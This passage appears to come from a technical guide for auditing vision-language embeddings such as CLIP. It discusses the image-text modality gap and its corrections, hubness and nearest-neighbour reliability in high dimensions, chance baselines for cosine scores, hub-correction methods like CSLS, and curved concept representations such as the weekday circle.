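A mixed collection of images and texts has the same problem. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, put pictures and captions from COCO and another dataset into one index and searched it with queries whose correct answers were always of the other type. Ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.0002 because items of the query's own type filled the top ranks. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) replaced the texts in a collection step by step with screenshots. CLIP's results got worse as the share of screenshots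 grew, then recovered once everything was a screenshot, because there were no longer any texts with an unfair advantage.

Newer systems have not solved this. *Chaos in the Text* (2026) tested retrievers made for mixed collections, using slides that existed as text, as an image and as both. Given text queries, the retrievers scored the text version highest on average, although the content was equivalent, and they could rank irrelevant texts above relevant images. An auditor who searches an archive of photographs and letters should therefore rank the two separately.

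### What the corrections assume and cost

Centring subtracts the average separately for images and texts, as SpLiCE does before describing pictures as lists of words. This assumes that the averages contain nothing of interest. If most of a museum's portraits show women, the average portrait contains some of the concept "woman", and subtracting it hides part of what the auditor wants to find. Averages from a broad outside collection avoid this but may fit the museum's pictures less well.

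Removing dominant directions deletes the few directions along which the embeddings vary most, or the one that separates images from texts, and assumes that they have no meaning. Whitening keeps every direction but rescales them all to have the same variance, which assumes that they matter equally. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets stretched ten times as much as one with 0.1, even if it contains only noise. Whitening also needs more items than the space has dimensions, because it uses the inverse of their covariance matrix. Boisnard's 301 artworks vary along at most 300 directions, so in a space of 512 dimensions their covariance matrix has no inverse.

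Sharma and Saxena tested four corrections on versions of CLIP and SigLIP. In every case, a single direction accounted for at least 94.4% of the squared distance between the image and text centres. Three of the corrections act only on that direction. The table shows the average changes. Classification means choosing a label for an image, and ordinary search means finding images by text or texts by image.

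| Correction | Classification accuracy | Recall in ordinary search | Ranking quality in mixed search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract each kind's average along the gap direction | −2.1 points | −6.9 points | +0.132 |
| Delete the gap direction | −2.1 points | −7.1 points | +0.135 |
| Delete it and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 points | −14.3 points | +0.122 |
| Centre images and texts fully | +2.5 points | −1.4 points | +0.169 |

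All four improve mixed search, where the gap does the most damage, but worsen ordinary search. Rescaling after the deletion is especially harmful because it stretches some items more than others. An item with a coordinate of 0.6 along the deleted direction has a remaining length of 0.8, so rescaling raises its scores by 25%. With a coordinate of 0.4, the increase is only 9%.

Many individual answers can change even when accuracy changes little. The first correction changed 27% of the predicted labels but lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, because newly correct answers offset many of the new errors. When applied only to the picture, this correction shifts each label's score by a fixed amount that depends on the label's wording, just as an offset moves the arbitrary zero of a bipolar axis. A share such as "60% of the portraits are closer to 'passive'" could therefore change just as much.

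Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *TowerBridge*, found larger losses on 24 versions of CLIP. They add up six recall figures, so dividing by six gives the average loss. Centring lowered recall by about 3.4 points, and deleting the two directions that correspond to the common average and the gap lowered it by about 8.1. Shrinking the same two directions by 10% improved every version, by 1.3 points on average. The directions therefore contain something useful, so deleting them is too drastic. However, the method needs thousands of correctly paired images and captions to find them.

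The effect of centring also varies with the task. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that centring lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.2 points on photographs of flowers and raised it by 4.1 points on satellite images. With generically worded labels, the gain on satellite images was 15.3 points. Sharma and Saxena did not include whitening in their comparison, so there is no matching figure for how much it reduces accuracy.

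Centring does not make the two kinds of score fully comparable. Images and texts remained distinguishable after centring in 21 of Sharma and Saxena's 23 combinations of model and dataset. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also finds that matching the averages does not merge the two distributions. An auditor who only compares how photographs score on the same phrases can leave the embeddings uncentred. Mixed comparisons need both centring and a check on pairs known to be unrelated.

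Changing the gap can change a measured bias. Liang and colleagues had CLIP label 10,954 photographs of faces, using labels that included "criminal" and "gorilla". Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 lowered the share of white faces given an offensive label from 15.7% to 13.7%, and that of Middle Eastern faces from 6.3% to 5.2%. Crime-related labels became more common when the gap was too narrow, and animal labels became more common when it was too wide. The photographs, labels and encoder weights stayed the same throughout, so a bias figure for CLIP is incomplete unless it is reported with any correction made to the gap.

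## What many dimensions do to nearest neighbours

A search always returns a nearest item, whatever distance and corrections an auditor chooses, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions that item may not be informative. All the items can be almost equally far from the query, so tiny differences determine their order. A few items can also be close to nearly every query, so they appear in searches for unrelated concepts.

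### When near and far become alike

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, studied how the nearest and farthest distances from a query change as the number of dimensions grows. The usual measure is the relative contrast:

$$\frac{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}{D_{\min}}=\frac{D_{\max}}{D_{\min}}-1$$

In one simulation, Beyer and colleagues scattered a million points at random on a line between 0 and 1. The farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. In 20 dimensions, it was only about four times as far, a relative contrast of 3.

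Their theorem gives a condition under which the contrast disappears. Let $D$ be the distance between a random query and a random item, and let $p$ be any fixed positive number. Suppose that, as the number of dimensions grows,

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{D^p}{\mathbb{E}[D^p]}\right)\to 0$$

If the spread of distances shrinks toward zero relative to their average as dimensions are added, the probability that the relative contrast is below any given positive value approaches 1. Independent coordinates satisfy this condition because the squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. With $d$ coordinates, the average of this sum grows like $d$ but its standard deviation grows only like $\sqrt d$, so the relative variation shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$.

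In another simulation, each coordinate was correlated with all the others, and the contrast between near and far points fell almost as fast. It did not fall when the points lay on a plane inside the larger space, because such data behave as if they had only two dimensions. Contrast also remains when the query falls inside a tight cluster. The cluster's members are then clearly closer than everything else, though the order among them means little. If the query falls outside every cluster, the choice of the nearest cluster becomes as doubtful as the choice of the nearest item. Combined queries are more likely to fall outside every cluster, because subtracting one phrase from another can move the query away from all the stored items.

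*What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* treats this as a problem of quality rather than speed. Finding the nearest item faster doesn't help if that item isn't meaningful.

### Why search can work anyway

Embeddings of length 1 often have very low contrast. If the best picture in a collection has a cosine of 0.30 with the query and the worst has 0.05, their Euclidean distances from the query are √1.4 ≈ 1.18 and √1.9 ≈ 1.38, so the relative contrast is about 0.16. Such cosines are ordinary for CLIP, yet a large version of CLIP ranks the right COCO photograph first for 36.5% of captions. A ranking can be meaningful despite low contrast because training has moved matching pictures and captions together. But the differences may be small enough for an irrelevant change to reverse them. An auditor can test this by rewording the query or cropping the pictures slightly, then counting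 how many of the top ten pictures stay in the top ten.

The more common reply to the theorem is that real data usually vary in fewer directions than they have coordinates. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of 50 data sets, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data can vary around a given point. A collection of film reviews with 11,885 coordinates had an intrinsic dimension of about 55, and a set of cancer measurements with 15,154 coordinates had one of about 10. There were exceptions, such as a collection of newsgroup posts with 7,827 coordinates and an intrinsic dimension of over 3,200. The reply is plausible for CLIP, but none of the 50 sets contained neural network embeddings, so it has to be checked for each model.

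### The chance level for a cosine

To judge whether a cosine is high, an auditor needs to know what unrelated vectors would score. The simplest baseline treats them as random directions. Let $u$ and $v$ have length 1, with $v$ pointing in a random direction. Rotating the space leaves cosines unchanged, so we can turn it until $u=(1,0,\dots,0)$. The cosine is then just $v_1$, the first coordinate of $v$. Its average is 0, because positive and negative values are equally likely. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate differs from the others, so each square averages $1/d$. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

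$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[v_1^2]}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}$$

The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.044 in 512 dimensions and 0.036 in 768. A cosine of 0.24 in 512 dimensions is therefore more than five standard deviations above chance. The closest of 10,000 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.17.

Real embeddings tend to cluster within a narrow core of the space, as *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes, so a baseline that assumes random directions is far too lenient. In the CLIP figures from the previous section, two unrelated captions have an average cosine of 0.51, which is more than 11 of the baseline's standard deviations above zero. An unrelated picture and caption have an average cosine of about 0.15, which is more than three standard deviations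 above zero. An auditor who relied on this baseline would conclude that nearly every caption is associated with every other.

Subtracting the average embedding removes most of this excess, but the cosines of unrelated items will still vary more than $1/\sqrt d$ suggests. The reason is that embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variances along the principal directions, which are perpendicular directions in which the data are uncorrelated. One definition of the effective dimension is

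$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1 have an effective dimension of 36/18 = 2. For two independent centred vectors, the squared dot product averages $\sum\lambda_i^2$, and each vector's squared length averages $\sum\lambda_i$, so their cosine has a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$. If a model with 512 coordinates had an effective dimension of 50, the standard deviation would be 0.14 instead of the 0.044 for an effective dimension of 512.

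It is more reliable to measure the chance level directly. In an illustrative audit, a photograph has a cosine of 0.24 with "surgeon". The auditor scores 5,000 photographs that have nothing to do with surgery against the same word, and finds an average of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The photograph is then 2.3 standard deviations above chance. If the scores are roughly normal, about 1% of unrelated photographs score higher, which is around a hundred in a collection of 10,000. The comparison items should have the same medium and format as the item in question. They must also be pictures if it is a picture, because of the modality gap. (Permutation tests, which a later section covers, extend the idea to groups of items.)

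This baseline corrects for a word that matches all pictures well, but not for a picture that matches all words well. The auditor can detect such a picture by scoring it against a few thousand unrelated phrases.

### Items that turn up everywhere

A hub is an item that appears among the nearest neighbours of unusually many queries. To find hubs, one runs many searches and counts how often each item $x$ enters the top $k$. This count is written $N_k(x)$. Radovanović and colleagues measure how uneven the counts are by their skewness:

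$$S=\frac{\mathbb{E}\!\left[(N_k-\mu)^3\right]}{\sigma^3}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. For example, suppose ten searches each return one item from a collection of five. If the counts are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, the skewness is 0. If they are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 2 and the average cubed deviation is 12, so the skewness is 12/8 = 1.5.

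Hubs appear even in random data. Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 points with coordinates drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and listed each point's five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. They then counted how many of these lists each point appeared in. The skewness of the counts rose from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. Switching to another distance measure rarely helps. Hubs also appeared with the fractional distances that Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2001 for high-dimensional data.

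Points near the centre of the data become hubs because they are closer than average to all other points. This happens in any number of dimensions, but the effect is stronger in many dimensions. Radovanović and colleagues studied normally distributed data, comparing a point at a typical distance from the centre with a point two standard deviations closer. They proved that, beyond some number of dimensions, the gap between the two points' average distances to other points keeps growing as dimensions are added. Real data usually form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the centres of those clusters.

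Skewness is again more closely related to the intrinsic dimension than to the number of coordinates. Across the 50 data sets, its rank correlation was 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of coordinates. Radovanović and colleagues also removed the dependencies between coordinates in a set of handwritten digits by shuffling each coordinate's values among the items, and skewness rose from 0.83 to 5.49.

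Cosine similarity produced no hubs when the data were normally distributed around the origin. Such data are spread evenly over all directions, and the cosine ignores length, so no item is more central than another. Embeddings that cluster around an average direction can still produce hubs. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between an item $x$ and a set of queries equals $x\cdot\bar q$, where $\bar q$ is the average query embedding, so an item close to $\bar q$ tends to score higher across searches.

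Since every list has only $k$ places, hubs crowd out other items. Anti-hubs, which appear in few lists or none, tend to lie far from everything else. They can also distort an audit. If a museum's only portraits of female surgeons are anti-hubs, a search may return none of them even though the model represents their content well.

Some hubs are legitimate, since a picture of a busy street may fit many captions well. *NeighborRetr* (2025) counted how often each image entered CLIP's top 15 for the text queries of a test set. It separates good hubs from bad ones and argues against removing hubs indiscriminately.

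Misleading hubs are common in practice, however. Alomari and colleagues defined hubs as the roughly 5% of COCO images that appeared in the most top-ten lists. Across 21 versions of CLIP, a median of 28.1% of the misses in text searches landed on one of these images. If misses were spread evenly across all the images, the figure would be about 5%.

### How a hub creates a false link

If a painting is a hub that appears in 30% of all top-ten lists, two unrelated searches will both return it 9% of the time. An auditor who searches a museum's collection for "grief" and then for "electricity" may find such a painting in both lists and mistakenly conclude that the model links the two concepts.

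Let $p_i$ be the share of lists that contain item $i$. Two unrelated searches then have on average

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

items in common. In a collection of 10,000 pictures without hubs, each picture appears in one top ten out of a thousand, so the expected overlap is 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01. If ten of the pictures are hubs that each appear in 30% of lists, they alone raise the overlap to 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. If the hubs appear independently of one another, about 61% of unrelated pairs of searches (1 − 0.91¹⁰) will then share at least one of them. An auditor who reports a shared result should therefore also report how often that item appears in other searches.

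Comparing two phrases on the same item is safer, because a boost shared by both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Bipolar axes have this advantage. The empty-template subtraction that Dreyer and colleagues used for neurons has a similar effect.

### The CSLS correction

Translation researchers developed a widely used correction to stop hub words from appearing as the translation of everything. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, call it cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

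$$\text{CSLS}(q,x)=2\cos(q,x)-r(q)-r(x)$$

Here $r(q)$ is the average cosine between the query and its $K$ nearest items, and $r(x)$ is the average cosine between the item and its $K$ nearest queries. They used $K=10$, and values of 5 and 50 gave essentially the same results.

Suppose one picture has a cosine of 0.30 with the query and a neighbourhood average of 0.27, while another has 0.28 and 0.18. If $r(q)$ is 0.25, their corrected scores are

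$$2\times0.30-0.25-0.27=0.08\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\times0.28-0.25-0.18=0.13$$

The second picture now ranks first because it matches the query far better than it matches its usual neighbours, whereas the first picture scores about as well with many other queries as with this one. *Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out that $r(q)$ is the same for all candidates, so it doesn't affect the order.

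In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, CSLS raised the share of English sentences whose Italian translation ranked first from 42.6% to 66.1%. The gain was smaller for translating single words from English to Spanish, from 77.4% to 81.4%.

CSLS only partly removes the advantage of an item whose cosines are all higher. If 0.10 is added to all of an item's cosines, the first term rises by 0.20 and $r(x)$ by 0.10, so the item's score still rises by 0.10, half of what it would without subtracting $r(x)$.

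### Testing items against a bank of queries

Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, applied such corrections to searches for pictures, videos and sounds. Their method scores each stored item against a bank of several thousand sample queries in advance, then uses these scores to correct later searches. The bank does not need to contain the queries that users will make. Besides CSLS, they tested the inverted softmax:

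$$\frac{e^{\beta\cos(q,x)}}{\sum_{b\in B}e^{\beta\cos(b,x)}}$$

where $B$ is the bank and $\beta$ sets how much the strongest matches count. This rule removes a uniform head start completely, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

Without correction, the right video came first for 14.9% of text queries in a video collection. The table shows how this percentage changed with three banks of 5,000 queries. The narrow bank contained the queries that returned the fewest different videos.

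| Correction | Bank from the same source | Bank of film descriptions | Narrow bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSLS | 16.8% | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| Inverted softmax | 17.1% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Dynamic inverted softmax | 17.0% | 14.9% | 14.9% |

With an unsuitable bank, CSLS and the inverted softmax did worse than no correction. The film descriptions also returned only a small part of the collection, so they could not be used to identify most of its hubs. The inverted softmax probably does worse than CSLS because it subtracts more. The dynamic version applies the correction only when the top result also ranked first for some query in the bank, which limits both the harm and the benefit.

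On COCO, Bogolin and colleagues reduced the skewness of the counts from 0.56 to 0.16. The share of captions for which the right photograph ranked first rose from 30.3% to 34.8% for one model and from 52.2% to 53.9% for a stronger one. *Balance Act* (2023) added a bank of stored items to the bank of queries. In one video test, the inverted softmax raised the share of correct first results from 18.2% to 21.2%, and adding the second bank raised it only to 21.8%.

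Pan and colleagues explain that the inverted softmax works because it evens out the total probability with which the queries retrieve each item. Their own method, Sinkhorn normalisation, also evens out the totals for the queries. It rescales the rows and columns of the score table in turn until all rows have the same total and all columns do too. They report consistent improvements in image, video and audio search.

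Giving every item an equal chance is questionable in an audit, because some pictures fit more of the auditor's queries than others. It makes sense in a benchmark where each caption belongs to one picture. In an audit, the choice of bank can also hide the association under study. If the bank contains ten paraphrases of "a female surgeon", photographs of female surgeons will have high neighbourhood averages, and CSLS will lower their rank. Auditors should use a broad bank, choose it before looking at the results, and publish the ranking with and without the correction.

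Alomari and colleagues reduced hubness by changing the model's embeddings instead. On COCO, the median share of misses that landed on the original hubs fell from 28.1% to 18.7%. This share excludes any new hubs the change created, but their general measures of hubness also fell for all 21 models.

Reducing the modality gap can, however, lead CLIP to assign a few labels to a disproportionate share of the pictures, which *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* calls "prediction-level hubness". Moving the images and texts towards each other raises scores most for the labels that lie farthest towards the text side. When the correction was large enough to make the two centres coincide, the size of a label's advantage had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with how often CLIP chose that label, across ten data sets. This may explain why crime-related labels became more common when Liang and colleagues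 narrowed the gap.

### What approximate search misses

All these counts assume that the software finds the true nearest neighbours, which approximate search sometimes misses. *Nearest Neighbor Queries in Metric Spaces* (1999) tested an early approximate method on random points in a square. The method found the true nearest neighbour 90% of the time, and on average 0.15 points were closer to the query than the one it returned. Those points had only two dimensions, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate a modern index with hundreds of dimensions would be.

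The error rate depends on the index, its settings and the data. An auditor can measure it by running a few hundred queries through both exact and approximate search and computing the recall, which is the share of the true top ten that the approximate search also returns. At 95% recall, the approximate search misses one true neighbour in every two lists on average. That hardly matters when browsing a museum's collection, but a single missing picture could falsify a report that no female surgeon appears in the top ten, so that search should be exact.

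## Curved concepts and flattened maps

Adding, subtracting and averaging embeddings move a query along straight lines through the latent space. Real inputs often lie on or near a curved surface of lower dimension, called a manifold. A straight line between two points on such a surface leaves it, just as a straight tunnel from Paris to Tokyo leaves the surface of the Earth. A combined query can therefore land on a point that no real input would produce. Curvature also means that some distances are distorted when software flattens the space into a two-dimensional map.

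### Seven days on a circle

The standard example of a curved concept is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days as points on a circle in calendar order. They grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar dictionary vectors, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. The months also formed a circle in both models, and so did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

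Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, spaced 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart. The average of two points separated by an angle $\theta$ lies in the direction halfway between them, at a distance of $\cos(\theta/2)$ from the centre. Monday and Thursday are 154.3° apart, so their average lies in the direction halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, only 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from both Tuesday and Wednesday, and 0.97 from both Monday and Thursday. A search for "Monday" plus "Thursday" would therefore return Tuesday and Wednesday ahead of the two days in the query.

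Rescaling the average to the usual length may not move it back to the circle. An activation represents many things besides the day, so the circle's centre can be far from the origin. If the centre were 3 units from the origin, perpendicular to the circle's plane, rescaling would increase the average's radius only from 0.22 to 0.23.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They gave the models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B completed 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in it with the average over all prompts. In the early layers, this influenced the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. When they tried positions inside and outside Mistral's circle, the results suggested that the model reads the day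 from the angle. GPT-2 also has the circle but completed only 8 of the prompts correctly, about the level of guessing, so finding a shape in a model's activations doesn't show that the model can use it.

### Distance along the manifold

The distance along a manifold is the length of the shortest path that stays on it. On the circle, the distance from Monday to Thursday is 3 × 2π/7 ≈ 2.69 along the curve and 1.95 in a straight line. From Monday to Tuesday, the two distances are almost equal, at 0.90 and 0.87. Curvature matters little for close neighbours and more for distant items. On a circle, both measures rank the days in the same order. On a horseshoe, the two ends can be close in a straight line but far apart along the curve, so the order can change.

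Software can estimate these distances from the stored items without a formula for the manifold. It links each item to its nearest neighbours and adds up the lengths of the links along the shortest route between two items. A single wrong link can create a shortcut across a gap. Hubs make this more likely because they link otherwise unrelated items.

A generative model offers another way to measure distance, because its decoder turns every point in the latent space into an output, such as a picture. The size of a step can then be defined by how much it changes the output. Let $g$ be the decoder and $z$ a point in the latent space. A very small step $dz$ changes the output by $J\,dz$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. This is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which output number $i$ changes with latent coordinate $j$. The squared size of the change is

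$$\lVert J\,dz\rVert^2=dz^{\top}\,(J^{\top}J)\,dz$$

The matrix $J^{\top}J$ is called the pullback metric, because it carries the distance between outputs back into the latent space. The length of a path $z(t)$ is the sum of all its small steps:

$$L=\int_0^1\sqrt{\dot z(t)^{\top}\,J^{\top}J\;\dot z(t)}\;dt$$

where $\dot z(t)$ is the speed and direction of travel and $J$ is taken at each point along the way. The shortest path between two points is a geodesic.

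For example, take a decoder that turns $(z_1,z_2)$ into $(z_1,\,z_2,\,z_1^2)$. Its Jacobian and pullback metric are

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\2z_1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^{\top}J=\begin{pmatrix}1+4z_1^2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

At $z_1=0$, a small step in the first coordinate changes the output by the same amount as the step. At $z_1=1$, the same step changes the output by √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much. The Euclidean distance is the same for both steps.

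The pullback metric also solves the problem of free scales from the film example. If someone stretches a latent coordinate and adjusts the decoder to compensate, the outputs and the distances stay the same.

However, the method needs a decoder, which CLIP does not have. An auditor could train one to generate pictures from CLIP's embeddings, but the distances would then depend on how well that decoder was fitted. The decoder would have no training data in the empty regions between real inputs. If its output happened to change little there, a path through an empty region would look short, even though the method is meant to avoid such paths. The distances also depend on how the auditor measures change in the output. If the auditor compares pixels, a different background can count for more than a different face. Calculating $J$ also takes a lot of compute, because it has about 400 million entries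 for a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels and a latent space of 512 dimensions.

### What lies between the days

In a language model, the later layers can take the place of the decoder. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) used the later layers this way to test whether the positions between the weekdays mean anything. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each day over many sentences and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved the activation along this curve in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28, near the end of the network.

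The steps changed little near each day and a lot between days. Gupta and colleagues also computed the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 and measured its size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the diagonal entries of $J^{\top}J$, so they were measuring the overall size of a pullback metric, though they do not use that term. This size had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the curve like the spokes of a wheel. They take this as a sign of seven separate states rather than a continuous circle.

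Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that would fall between the days. They tried the time of day because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday. Clock times caused the same shifts, but the largest was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction they had derived from early and late times, which lay outside the circle's plane, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

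Uncertainty about the day also moved the activation inwards along one day's spoke, rather than into the gap between days. The more evenly a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" was split between the two days, the further inwards the activation moved. At an even split, the radius was 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence named one day as certain. The same pattern appeared for days three apart, such as Monday and Thursday, whose average lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Averaging two concepts may therefore not give auditors the model's representation of "either one".

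In ordinary web text, activations for the days of the week formed seven separate clusters once Gupta and colleagues removed what the context adds to every day alike. To do this, they replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation across the seven versions. The scatter among activations for the same day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. Before the subtraction, the wide scatter might have suggested that some activations lay between days.

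The evidence from the Jacobian is weaker than the evidence from real sentences. Part of the pattern comes from the model's scores for weekday names in its output, and low sensitivity may not mark the regions that real inputs occupy. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation at layer 28 instead of layer 2, the output changed more smoothly, as another group had found earlier. They argue that the late layers feed almost directly into the output, so smoothness there is weak evidence of how the model represents the day. Days are also discrete, and a continuous concept such as colour might give a different result. A smooth curve through a few known points guarantees nothing about the points in between, so an auditor who follows a curve will not necessarily get better results than one who follows a straight line.

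### The order of time in image-text models

Time is a better candidate for a continuous curve, because there are many years and they have a natural order. In *A Matter of Time*, Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025) tested whether 37 image-text models can estimate when an object first appeared. They collected 10,091 pictures of cars, mobile phones, ships and other objects, dated between 1715 and 2024. For every year from 1700 to 2024, they embedded a phrase such as "Was built in the year 1950". A model's estimate for a picture was the year whose phrase matched it best.

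The best model, a version of EVA-CLIP, was off by 6.2 years on average, and the best of OpenAI's CLIP models by 6.8. The worst model was off by 145 years. The wording of the phrase greatly affected the error. In one comparison, CLIP was off by an average of 48 years when the phrase was only the year, and by 9 years with "Was built in the year". The best averages are also low largely because cars and phones make up 87% of the pictures. The best EVA-CLIP model was off by less than three years for both, but by 33 years for musical instruments.

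Tekaya and colleagues then projected CLIP's embeddings into three dimensions. The 325 year phrases formed a bent curve in roughly chronological order, and pictures from known years fell near the matching part of it. Projecting onto about 13 dimensions was enough to date the pictures about as well as possible.

Tekaya and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the year phrases and dated each picture by the nearest point on it. This reduced the average error from 9.5 to 8.8 years for a smaller version of CLIP, but the error rose from 7.7 to 7.8 years for a version of EVA-CLIP. The curve put the years in almost perfect order, but this isn't independent evidence, because they built it from year phrases already sorted by date.

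Tekaya and colleagues' one-dimensional projection is more informative. For CLIP, it ordered the years with a rank correlation of 0.96 with the true order, without access to the dates. They stress that time has a curved structure in these models, in contrast to earlier studies that found it to be linear in language models. But their projection method, kernel PCA with cosine similarity, amounts to scaling the vectors to length 1 and projecting them onto a straight axis, so a single straight direction puts the years in nearly the right order.

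These findings are compatible, because a curve can bend while moving steadily in one direction. The points $(t,t^2)$ lie on a parabola, yet the first coordinate alone gives their exact order along it. An auditor who only wants to rank pictures from old to new can use a straight axis, but someone who wants to know which year lies halfway between 1900 and 2000 in the model's representation would need the curve.

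The order of the phrases might also reflect the numbers in them rather than time. CLIP could place "1801" near "1802" because they look alike as text. One could check this by embedding phrases such as "item number 1801" and seeing whether they form the same curve. This can't explain the picture estimates, since they require a link between an object's appearance and a year.

An audit could use a timeline like this to check, for instance, whether a model dates photographs of African cities earlier than photographs of European cities from the same year. Tekaya and colleagues mention an earlier study in which OpenCLIP tended to date photographs taken from 1950 to 1999 too early, so a shift measured in only one group might just reflect this general tendency.

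### The case for straight directions

Many researchers assume that straight directions are enough to represent concepts. The linear representation hypothesis, for which Engels and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, among others, holds that every concept corresponds to a one-dimensional line in the latent space and that an activation is a sum of a few such concepts. Plenty of evidence supports it. Researchers have found straight directions for the truth of a statement, for latitude and longitude, and for people's years of birth. The gender axes that closely matched survey ratings were also linear, as is the additive structure of phrases in CLIP.

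Whether the weekday circle contradicts the hypothesis depends on what counts as a single concept. Two coordinates describe the circle, and each is a straight direction. Engels and colleagues therefore call a representation truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation can split it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Dog breeds fail it because a dog usually has only one breed. The circle passes because a point at its far right cannot also be at its top. Engels and colleagues reject only the claim that all concepts are one-dimensional, and accept that the circle lies in a plane.

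The researchers also found few such cases. Among 1,000 groups of features in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for being multi-dimensional, and they say it is unclear why they did not find more that they could interpret. In 2025 work that Gupta and colleagues mention, Modell and colleagues present a general theory relating the shape of a representation to the structure of the concept. But the weekday results also fit a simpler picture, in which each day has its own straight spoke and certainty determines how far out along it the activation lies.

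A straight axis is a reasonable starting point for a contrast such as "man" and "woman". Cyclic concepts, such as seasons or times of day, need at least two axes. For ordered concepts, the auditor can check the middle of the range. For example, they could embed phrases for every age from 10 to 90 and see whether the scores on an axis from "young" to "old" rise steadily and how far the phrases lie from the line. If the phrases for age 50 lie far from the line but the scores still rise with age, the auditor can safely use the axis to rank phrases by age, but not to interpolate between "young" and "old".

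### Paths across a sphere

CLIP scales its embeddings to length 1, so they all lie on a sphere. The straight line between two of them passes through the inside of the sphere, while the shortest path on the surface follows a great circle. For an equal mix of two queries, the choice of path makes no difference to a search, because the sum points to the middle of the great-circle path and cosine similarity ignores the sum's length. For unequal mixes, the two paths give slightly different directions. If two queries are 60° apart, which is typical of unrelated captions in CLIP, a point a quarter of the way along the great circle is 15° from the first query, while the sum with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 is 13.9° from it.

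The additive decomposition of phrases also has a version that follows the sphere. The software finds the average position on the sphere and describes each embedding by the direction and length of the shortest path to it from that average. It splits these descriptions into additive parts, such as one for colour and one for object, and converts any new sum back into a point on the sphere. If all the embeddings, including those of the stored items, are at the same angle from the average, this version ranks the items in the same order as the straight-line version. The more the angles vary, the more the rankings can differ. In CLIP, common scenes lie closer to the average than distinctive ones, so the choice of version matters most in collections that contain both.

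A path that stays on the sphere can still pass far from real inputs. *Navigating CLIPedia* (Nickl, 2026) describes a search engine for about 30 million paragraphs and 2.2 million pictures from Wikipedia, embedded with OpenCLIP. Nickl followed a great circle from the embedding of "Column Capital", through that of "Frieze", to the point opposite the start. Searches along the path returned few distinct items, despite the millions available. Nickl compares the space to an archipelago, with dense islands of items surrounded by emptiness. The opposite point also has no obvious meaning, since antonyms do not lie at opposite points in CLIP.

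Nickl's alternative is to gather the 100 or 1,000 items that best match the two endpoints and fit a flexible ring to them. The path then passes through regions that contain items, but its shape depends on which items are in the collection. Nickl measures the engine's speed and search accuracy but not whether these paths are more meaningful than straight ones.

### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

People who want to see a latent space usually flatten it into two dimensions, with each item as a dot, as in VLM-Explore's map of features. Some distortion is unavoidable because a 768-dimensional space can hold 769 points that are all equally far from one another, while a plane can hold only three. If ten professions were equally far apart in a model's latent space, any flat map would show some closer together than others.

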